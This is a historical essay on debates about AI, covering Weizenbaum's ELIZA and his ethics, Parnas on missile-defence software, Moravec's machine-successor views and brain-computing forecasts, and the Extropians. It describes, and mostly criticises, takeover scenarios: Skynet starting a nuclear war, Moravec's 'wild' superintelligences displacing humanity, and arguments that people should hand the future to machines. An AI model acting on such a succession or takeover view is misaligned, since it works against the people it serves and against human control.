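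Penrose's argument doesn't adequately explain how the mathematicians know that the statement is true. The statement is true only if the rules are free of contradiction, and a computer can prove that conditional claim as well as a person can. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematicians must be sure that the rules are free of contradiction. If their own thinking followed some immensely complicated set of rules, they might have no way to be sure of this. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that people asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

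Whatever the answer, the argument no longer gives any reason to expect computers to lack mathematical originality. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the same month an Anthropic model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Philosophers can still dispute whether these systems understand their proofs.

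### A program that seemed to listen

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about what people would ask computers to do than about what computers could not do. His worry began with ELIZA, a program he wrote that let users hold typed conversations with a computer. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into such conversations, although people now remember it as the first chatbot.

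Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program, also called ELIZA, that scans a sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has a list of patterns that split the sentence into parts, and each pattern has templates for building a reply. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The program finds the keyword "you" and tries a pattern that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching template puts the third part between "What makes you think I" and "you", so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you", and it would handle "admire" or "outrank" the same way.

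If the user had left out "me", the pattern would not have matched and the program would have tried others, ending with one that needs only the word "you". When it finds no keyword, it gives an empty remark or returns to something the user said before. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman types the word "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether this has to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The program retrieved that earlier statement only because it found no keyword in "Bullies", though the reply looks perceptive.

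The keywords, patterns and templates were in a separate script, which anyone could replace. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. A user who assumes the same of the program credits it with intelligence it lacks.

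Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would stop seeming intelligent once he explained how it worked, as programs usually do, but this did not happen. His secretary, who had watched him develop it for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few sentences with it. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* notes that other people also wanted to talk to it in private, and that some believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Psychiatrists saw a practical use for such programs. Kenneth Colby of Stanford University, who had written a similar one, suggested with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists.

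### Weizenbaum's case against calculation

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum asked why trained psychiatrists would consider automating therapy. He concluded that they must already have thought of therapy as a technique for processing information, and of their patients as something like machines. According to Loeb's *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (2021), Weizenbaum thought the proper question was whether computers should do certain things, not whether they could.

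His central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle hand to a machine. Choosing requires judgment, which also draws on emotion and other things that are not mathematical, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*. For example, a program might calculate how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime, but a person still has to choose whether to give the prisoner another chance. That person can feel how serious the choice is and take responsibility for it.

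McCarthy once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that people learn much of what they know about human affairs by growing up with a human body, among other people. He thought a computer might become extremely intelligent, but that its experience would be so different from ours that its intelligence would always be alien in some matters. Today's systems weaken this argument a little because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, which Weizenbaum did not foresee, but they still do not grow up with a human body among other people.

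Weizenbaum named two kinds of computer application that people should avoid, or at least approach with great caution. The first kind, in his view, ought to disgust any civilised person. His examples were connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, and replacing people with computers in tasks that call for respect, understanding and love. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. He included automatic speech recognition here because he expected governments to use it to listen in on private conversations.

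Weizenbaum's first test, disgust, is unreliable, since people have also felt disgust at surgery and at marriages between races. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, found Weizenbaum's guidelines incomplete and subjective. The education writer Stephen Downes likewise thinks Weizenbaum argues well that science needs moral limits but less well about where to put them. The second test, whether a system's effects are reversible, is more useful because people can at least discuss it.

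The strongest part of the book concerns programs that nobody understands. Teams write large programs over many years, patch them when they fail and then move on to other jobs. Eventually no one can explain the whole program, but the organisation depends on it. Wiener had warned that understanding might come too late, and Weizenbaum thought that for many large systems it would never come. Nobody is then responsible for a decision, because an official can say that the computer made it and the programmers can say that they only wrote a small part of the program.

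Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility does not depend on machines being stupid or lacking emotions, so it would still hold if machines improved. It applies at least as well to systems that learn, because nobody wrote out their behaviour. But it proves less than Weizenbaum wanted, because people also use committees and regulations to avoid responsibility. A law that holds a named official responsible for every decision might solve part of the problem without banning the computer.

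Weizenbaum also blamed what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the tendency to treat every question as a technical one. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* recounts that during the Vietnam War, some scientists wanted to stop the bombing but did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed widespread use of landmines instead. They looked for a better way to achieve the government's goal without questioning the goal itself.

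### McCarthy's hostile review

McCarthy, by then head of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". He thought that vague but vehement moralising invites authoritarian abuse, because somebody has to decide what the rules mean in each case. He saw nothing wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. He also linked Weizenbaum's views to the New Left and read him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people.

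In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had written of seeing "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. McCarthy had misread him on this point, though with some cause, since an intelligence that must always be alien to some human affairs is limited in at least that respect. In 1983, reviewing a book on Japan's computer plans in The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum himself called the ambition to have machines solve the whole range of human problems absurd. The political accusation was a poor argument, because a claim about responsibility is no less true when radicals agree with it.

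On therapy, Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and that the harm a cure does matters too. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. This is a good reply to McCarthy's narrow test, but it is also a prediction that researchers could check by asking patients, and Weizenbaum offered no such evidence. McCarthy was right that banning a treatment that might help people needs more support than a fear about human culture.

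McCarthy's worry about who would interpret the rules was also reasonable. Weizenbaum said that people need no experts to tell them what is right. This avoids creating a priesthood but leaves no way to settle disagreements. Engineers who shared Weizenbaum's concern would need more definite standards and a way to act on them together.

### Computer ethics and automated war

Philosophers had begun to work on such standards. Walter Maner, then teaching at Old Dominion University, started using the term "computer ethics" in the mid-1970s, when he noticed that computers made some problems in medical ethics worse and created others. He taught a course on the subject and circulated a kit to help other teachers start their own. In 1985 Deborah Johnson published an influential textbook arguing that computers mostly raise new versions of old moral questions about privacy, property and responsibility.

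In his 1985 article "What Is Computer Ethics?", James Moor explained why existing rules often seemed not to cover the use of computers. Programmers can adapt a computer to almost any task, so people keep gaining abilities for which they have no policy. Much of what a computer does is also invisible to its users. A travel agent might not notice, for example, that an airline's reservation system lists the airline's own flights first. Moor's version of Weizenbaum's complaint about programs nobody understands is more practical, because he tells people to look for the values that a programmer has built in.

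Military computing brought these concerns into politics. In 1981, computer scientists at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto started an email discussion about nuclear war that grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). In 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on intelligent machines, including a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. According to the plan, defence against nuclear missiles would have to be so fast that it would probably rely almost completely on automated systems.

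CPSR's members replied that computers are least reliable in situations their designers did not foresee, which are common in war. More artificial intelligence would not remove the problem, because programs that use rules of thumb can fail in ways that are even harder to predict. The group also feared that leaders who were promised clever machines would believe they could safely shorten the time for decisions.

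President Reagan had meanwhile proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet missiles. David Parnas, a leading expert on software engineering, joined the panel advising on its computers and resigned in June 1985. His objection was technical. He had long advised the US Navy and did not object to military work in general. The software would have to identify and track missiles whose behaviour the designers could not know in advance, while an enemy tried to deceive it and destroyed some of the computers. No one could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers normally find serious errors during the first months of real use, but this program's first real use would last only minutes.

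Parnas explained why engineers cannot cope with uncertainty in software as they do in a bridge, by making it stronger than necessary. A slightly heavier load usually bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer can learn a lot from a few tests about how the beam will behave under the loads in between. A program can work for one input and fail completely for the next, because a single wrong instruction may send it down a different path. If a program depends on just 50 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2⁵⁰, or more than a thousand trillion, combinations to check. At a million tests a second, this would take about 36 years.

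A panel set up by the defence programme replied in December 1985 that the task was feasible if the designers divided the system into loosely connected parts. This would keep one failure from bringing down the rest and make the parts easier to test. But it does not answer Parnas's main point, because the enemy would still choose the conditions of the first full test. Parnas had shown that nobody could know the shield would work, not that it would fail. That was enough to defeat the shield's purpose of making nuclear missiles obsolete, because a government that could not trust its shield would have to keep its missiles.

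James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) gave the public a different picture of the danger. The American military entrusts its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Skynet takes over deliberately, but CPSR and Parnas feared that a computer with no aims of its own would make a mistake too quickly for people to correct it. *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer cannot tell a game from a war and nearly launches real missiles to win, came closer to their fear.

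On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had only minutes to assess the warning, and a fully automatic system would have left no time for a person to do so.

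## Did Moravec and the Extropians think humans should welcome machine successors?

Weizenbaum and Parnas wanted people to keep control of the most important decisions. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who also wrote equations for Vinge's Singularity, expected people to lose control of all of them, probably during the twenty-first century, and thought they should accept it. He argued this in two popular books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The Extropians read him enthusiastically, but most of them hoped to become superhuman themselves rather than make way for superhuman machines.

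### The case for bowing out

In *Mind Children*, as lukeprog quotes him, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that even machines as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. Elsewhere in the book, he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought people had very little choice about building such machines, because each step brings profit and competitive advantage to whoever takes it, and because a culture that stops growing will sooner or later meet a disaster it can't handle, such as a deadly virus or an asteroid.

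The argument about disasters is partly mathematical. The worst disasters are the rarest, so a culture that grows fast enough can keep ahead of them and has some chance of surviving for ever. As an invented example, suppose the risk of destruction is 10 per cent every century. The chance of lasting 50 centuries is then about 1 in 200. If growth instead halves the risk each century from 10 per cent, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

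But this calculation is about the survival of a culture, which Moravec expected machines to carry on without people. Someone who fears asteroids because they would kill everyone gains little from a defence that also leaves nobody alive. The argument is a good reason to build machines that help people deal with disasters, but it is a reason to hand the future to machines only if their survival counts as ours.

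Moravec thought humans should welcome machine successors because he regarded them as descendants. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he called them "ourselves in more potent form" and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought people could first arrange a comfortable retirement by creating "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, but he expected the future to belong to "wild" ones, beyond human constraints.

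He described this retirement to the science fiction writer Charles Platt, whose profile *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) appeared in *Wired*. Moravec predicted that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people, and governments would tax robot-run companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. People would write laws into the robots' programs, including one that forced dangerously large companies to split up. Platt objected that the companies would look for loopholes. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

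In Moravec's own account, the retirement ends after a company with a research division in space goes bankrupt and its robots carry on without an owner. They compete for matter and energy, improve rapidly and eventually want to use the Earth. Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" and told Platt that it would not mean human extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

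The comparison fails in one important way, because parents die whether or not they have children, but the people in Moravec's story would have gone on having descendants of their own if the robots had not displaced them. He also expected the machines to share human goals and values, according to the abstract of *Robot*. That is plausible for machines that people have just programmed, but much less so for wild machines after a long competition in space, because competition would favour whatever goals helped a machine acquire resources.

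Some reviewers were hostile. Platt reports that Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, a comparison that expresses alarm but does not identify a mistake in the book. Killheffer (1999), reviewing *Robot* in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, asked the more useful question of why anyone would choose such a future. He had long supported artificial intelligence and found Moravec's reasoning hard to fault, but thought that no species should accept extinction without a fight. He also noted that Arthur C. Clarke had been as calm as Moravec in 1962, when Clarke asked why people should expect their species to be immortal if no individual is.

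Moravec replied, in effect, that nobody would have to choose the whole future at once. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious and to have their interests at heart. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. This plausibly explains how people could arrive at an outcome none of them wanted, but calling that outcome inevitable gives them no reason to approve of it. If they can still influence the outcome, they need to know whether it is good.

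### Moving a mind into a computer

Moravec was disappointed by the idea of living for ages only to listen to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, therefore offers individuals a way to take part through uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer.

The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments measure the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models the activity of that layer. The patient then presses a button, and electrodes replace the layer's signals with the program's output. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and repeats the procedure a little deeper. Eventually the skull is empty, the abandoned body dies and the patient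 wakes up in a new one.

The thought experiment is persuasive because no single layer seems to make the difference between a person and a machine. In his February 1990 review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, Penrose replied that awareness might fade gradually. The patient might not notice the loss of a small part of the brain, and with each layer there would be less of the patient left to notice anything.

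The button can't show whether the patient's experience survives, because the surgeon has adjusted the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The rest of the brain receives the same input, so the patient will report no difference even if some experience has disappeared. The test shows that behaviour survives, which is enough only for someone who already believes, as Moravec did, that a person is a pattern and that any machine running the pattern is that person.

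Searle argued that programs do not understand anything. Penrose pointed out that if Searle was right, Moravec's plan would leave the planet under the rule of "insentient robots". Good had considered such a world in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. He called it a "zombie world" and gave it a value of zero, which he thought better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery. Moravec told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove otherwise. That is a fair reply to someone who is certain that machines cannot be conscious, but anyone deciding whether to give them the planet would want better evidence that they are.

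Uploading offers people a way into the machine world, but they might not remain the same people for long, and few would stay recognisably human. Moravec expected uploaded people to run a thousand times faster, alter their capacity for boredom and trade memories until they remembered mostly other people's experiences. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 review in *The New Yorker*, suggested that man may make himself extinct on the day he makes himself immortal, because so much of human life and art depends on knowing that we will die.

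### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his dates on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. He started with the retina because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in its part of the image roughly ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

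To scale this up to the whole brain, Moravec noted in 1989 that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, and he chose 10,000 as a compromise. This gave ten trillion instructions a second, or 10 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he scaled by volume alone and reached 100 million MIPS. Hardware parity, the point at which a computer matches the brain's estimated speed, now required ten times the computing speed. His predicted date for it hardly changed, because computers had begun to improve faster. The price of a given amount of computing had been halving about every two years, but by the late 1990s it was halving every year.

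Others counted the connections between neurons instead. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶.

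| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date of hardware parity |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988–89 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer around 2010, personal computer around 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer between 2004–2008 and 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer by 2019 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but the dates are fairly close. If computers double in speed every year, an error of that size shifts the date by only about 13 years. The closeness of the dates made the forecasts look more certain than the neuroscience behind them. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. His own rough estimate was 100 times Moravec's.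 Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical, but said he would use another part of the brain only if he had programs to compare it with.

Moravec had also been wrong before. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's speed at only a trillion operations a second, and thought an effort like the Apollo programme could build a machine to match it in about ten years. Near the end of the decade he thought it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer.

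### What happened when the hardware arrived

The later hardware forecasts were good. Several supercomputers had passed Moravec's first figure by the early 2000s. Bostrom noted in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the second figure, within the range he had given. The American supercomputer Summit passed his upper bound in 2018.

When home computers reached Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS depends on how one converts instructions into floating-point operations, the measure manufacturers now quote. Grace (2015) put the figure at about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second, which a $699 graphics card reached in 2020. If each instruction counts as one operation, a $1,999 card reached it in January 2025. Moravec was right either way, although graphics cards reach such speeds only on work that can be split into many similar pieces. The $1,000 computer that Kurzweil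 expected to match the brain's speed did not arrive by 2019, and the 2025 card runs at about 1/200 of the speed he required.

Human-level artificial intelligence did not arrive when the hardware did. In October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a race across 132 miles of desert, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. By 2018 programs had beaten the best human players at Go, though none could hold a sensible conversation for long. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs that were often wrong.

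Parity concerns the speed needed to run a mind that somebody has already trained, and training one can take far more computing. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which would take a 100-million-MIPS machine about a century. Moravec partly foresaw this in the 1998 paper, where he expected large computers at the factory to learn from huge sets of examples and then copy the results into many cheaper robots. But he also argued that nobody would devote a $20 million computer to producing one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. His point about copying answers this objection, because a company that trains one system can sell its services to millions of people.

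Hanson's main objection in the peer commentary was that a lack of knowledge, rather than speed, might be holding some fields back. Chess and speech programs had improved with faster computers, but researchers had often avoided such fields because they knew computers were too slow for them. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in 20 years. Ten researchers with the same budget would have powerful enough machines after 14 years, but he doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error.

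Both men were partly right. Language models did need a great deal of knowledge, but they acquired it by being trained, with enormous computing power, on text that people had already written. Hardware parity is therefore a reasonable guide to when human-level machines might become affordable, if someone has found a way to train them. It does not predict when someone will find a way, or what goals the machines will have.

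Moravec was more original about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He pictured human skills as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, because they had evolved over a far longer time. AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson reported in October 2026, while housework is still hard for robots. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected robots that could dust and take out the garbage by 2010, but most household robots in 2010 only cleaned floors. Conversation proved easier than its place in the landscape suggests, perhaps because machines had so much written language to learn from.

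### The Extropians

Max More, an English philosophy student at the University of Southern California, and his fellow student Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They defined extropy, which they meant as the opposite of entropy, as a measure of a system's intelligence, order and capacity to grow. More's principles of the early 1990s were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order reflected the group's libertarian politics. By 1998 he had replaced boundless expansion with perpetual progress, and spontaneous order with an open society.

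The movement's ideas about AI developed mostly on its mailing list, which opened in 1991. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so much of the record is missing. In a later post, *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told subscribers in March 1998 that the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* was out, with Moravec's hardware paper in it, and invited them to join the new World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanism is the wider view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Hanson and Sandberg, both active on the list, criticised Moravec's paper and commented on drafts of Bostrom's own.

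A subscriber called phoenix (1999) questioned exponential curves after hearing Kurzweil talk in a San Francisco bookshop in January 1999. In *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, phoenix objected that one doubling a year until 2050 meant about 50 more doublings, when Kurzweil counted only 32 in the past century.

The list's membership overlapped with that of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded in California in 1986 to prepare for molecular machines. Drexler had warned about superhuman AI in *Engines of Creation*, so people who came to Foresight for nanotechnology also encountered that warning. Both groups tended to discuss the dangers of a technology before it existed, but they also strongly wanted it to arrive, and few members had much reason to ask whether outsiders wanted it.

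### Four attitudes to superhuman machines

Max More was the least worried. He thought people could improve themselves as their machines improved, so the successors would be people who had chosen to change, and nobody would have to be replaced. He also recommended optimism as a practice, because he thought people who expect to solve problems are more likely to try. This is sensible advice for individuals, but it assumes that people can improve as fast as machines. Moravec gave a good reason to doubt that, which is that a person who wants to improve has to start with a brain, while engineers can redesign a machine from scratch.

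Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who joined the list as a teenager, wanted to reach the Singularity as soon as possible. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" he wrote that humanity's sole responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself. He reasoned that if life has a real purpose, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover it and act on it, and that if life has none, nothing is lost. The argument assumes that intelligence automatically brings good aims and that human lives are worthless unless some purpose beyond them exists. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine, but later changed his mind. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argued that building one with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

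Bostrom treated superintelligence as something to forecast. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and set out a case that it would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. (He explained in 2008 that he had meant only to present a case, and put the chance of its arriving by 2033 at less than half.) He wrote that people might see it as a threat to human survival, and that experts disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee its obedience. He expected development to continue even without a guarantee, partly because rivals might be unable to agree on a ban, and partly because some people would not think the gradual replacement of humans a bad thing, which was Moravec's view. Bostrom had identified the main problem, but in this paper he wrote far more about processor speeds than about how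 to solve it.

Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build an artificial brain in Japan, predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects". Cosmists would want to build them, and Terrans would rather go to war than accept the risk. He thought the war would come in the later twenty-first century and kill billions. He leaned towards the Cosmists and continued his research.

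De Garis took opposition more seriously than Moravec, who assumed people would get used to the machines. If Terrans believed the artilects would exterminate humanity, they could see an attack as self-defence. But people also settle bitter disputes through elections, treaties and laws, and de Garis gave little reason to think these would fail. A war would also require both sides to be large, well armed and convinced that the machines were about to arrive.

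### The dispute over this inheritance

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the current race to build general artificial intelligence grew out of transhumanism, Extropianism and related movements. In their view, this optimism rests less on science than on an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and a second wave of eugenics, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). The critics have some evidence. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians list that contained a racial slur and a racist claim about intelligence. The suspicion isn't new. The newsletter of the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group (1999), made up of space enthusiasts interested in nanotechnology, listed an item called "Transhumanism: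 The New Master Race?" next to news from the Foresight Institute.

Defenders reply that an argument's origin does not determine whether it is true. James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh also objected in 2023 that the critics treat very different people as a single movement and ignore transhumanists on the political left. Both replies have merit. Wiener and Good published their warnings long before *Extropy* existed, and giving a machine a misstated purpose would be equally dangerous whether or not the Extropians were bigots.

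The history can still reveal assumptions that a like-minded group failed to question. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of transformative AI depend on technical knowledge and on beliefs about history, such as how long a trend will continue. They add that believing transformation is inevitable creates pressure to get there first. Moravec's boulder metaphor is an example, because companies and governments that think nobody can stop AI have a reason to speed up its development.
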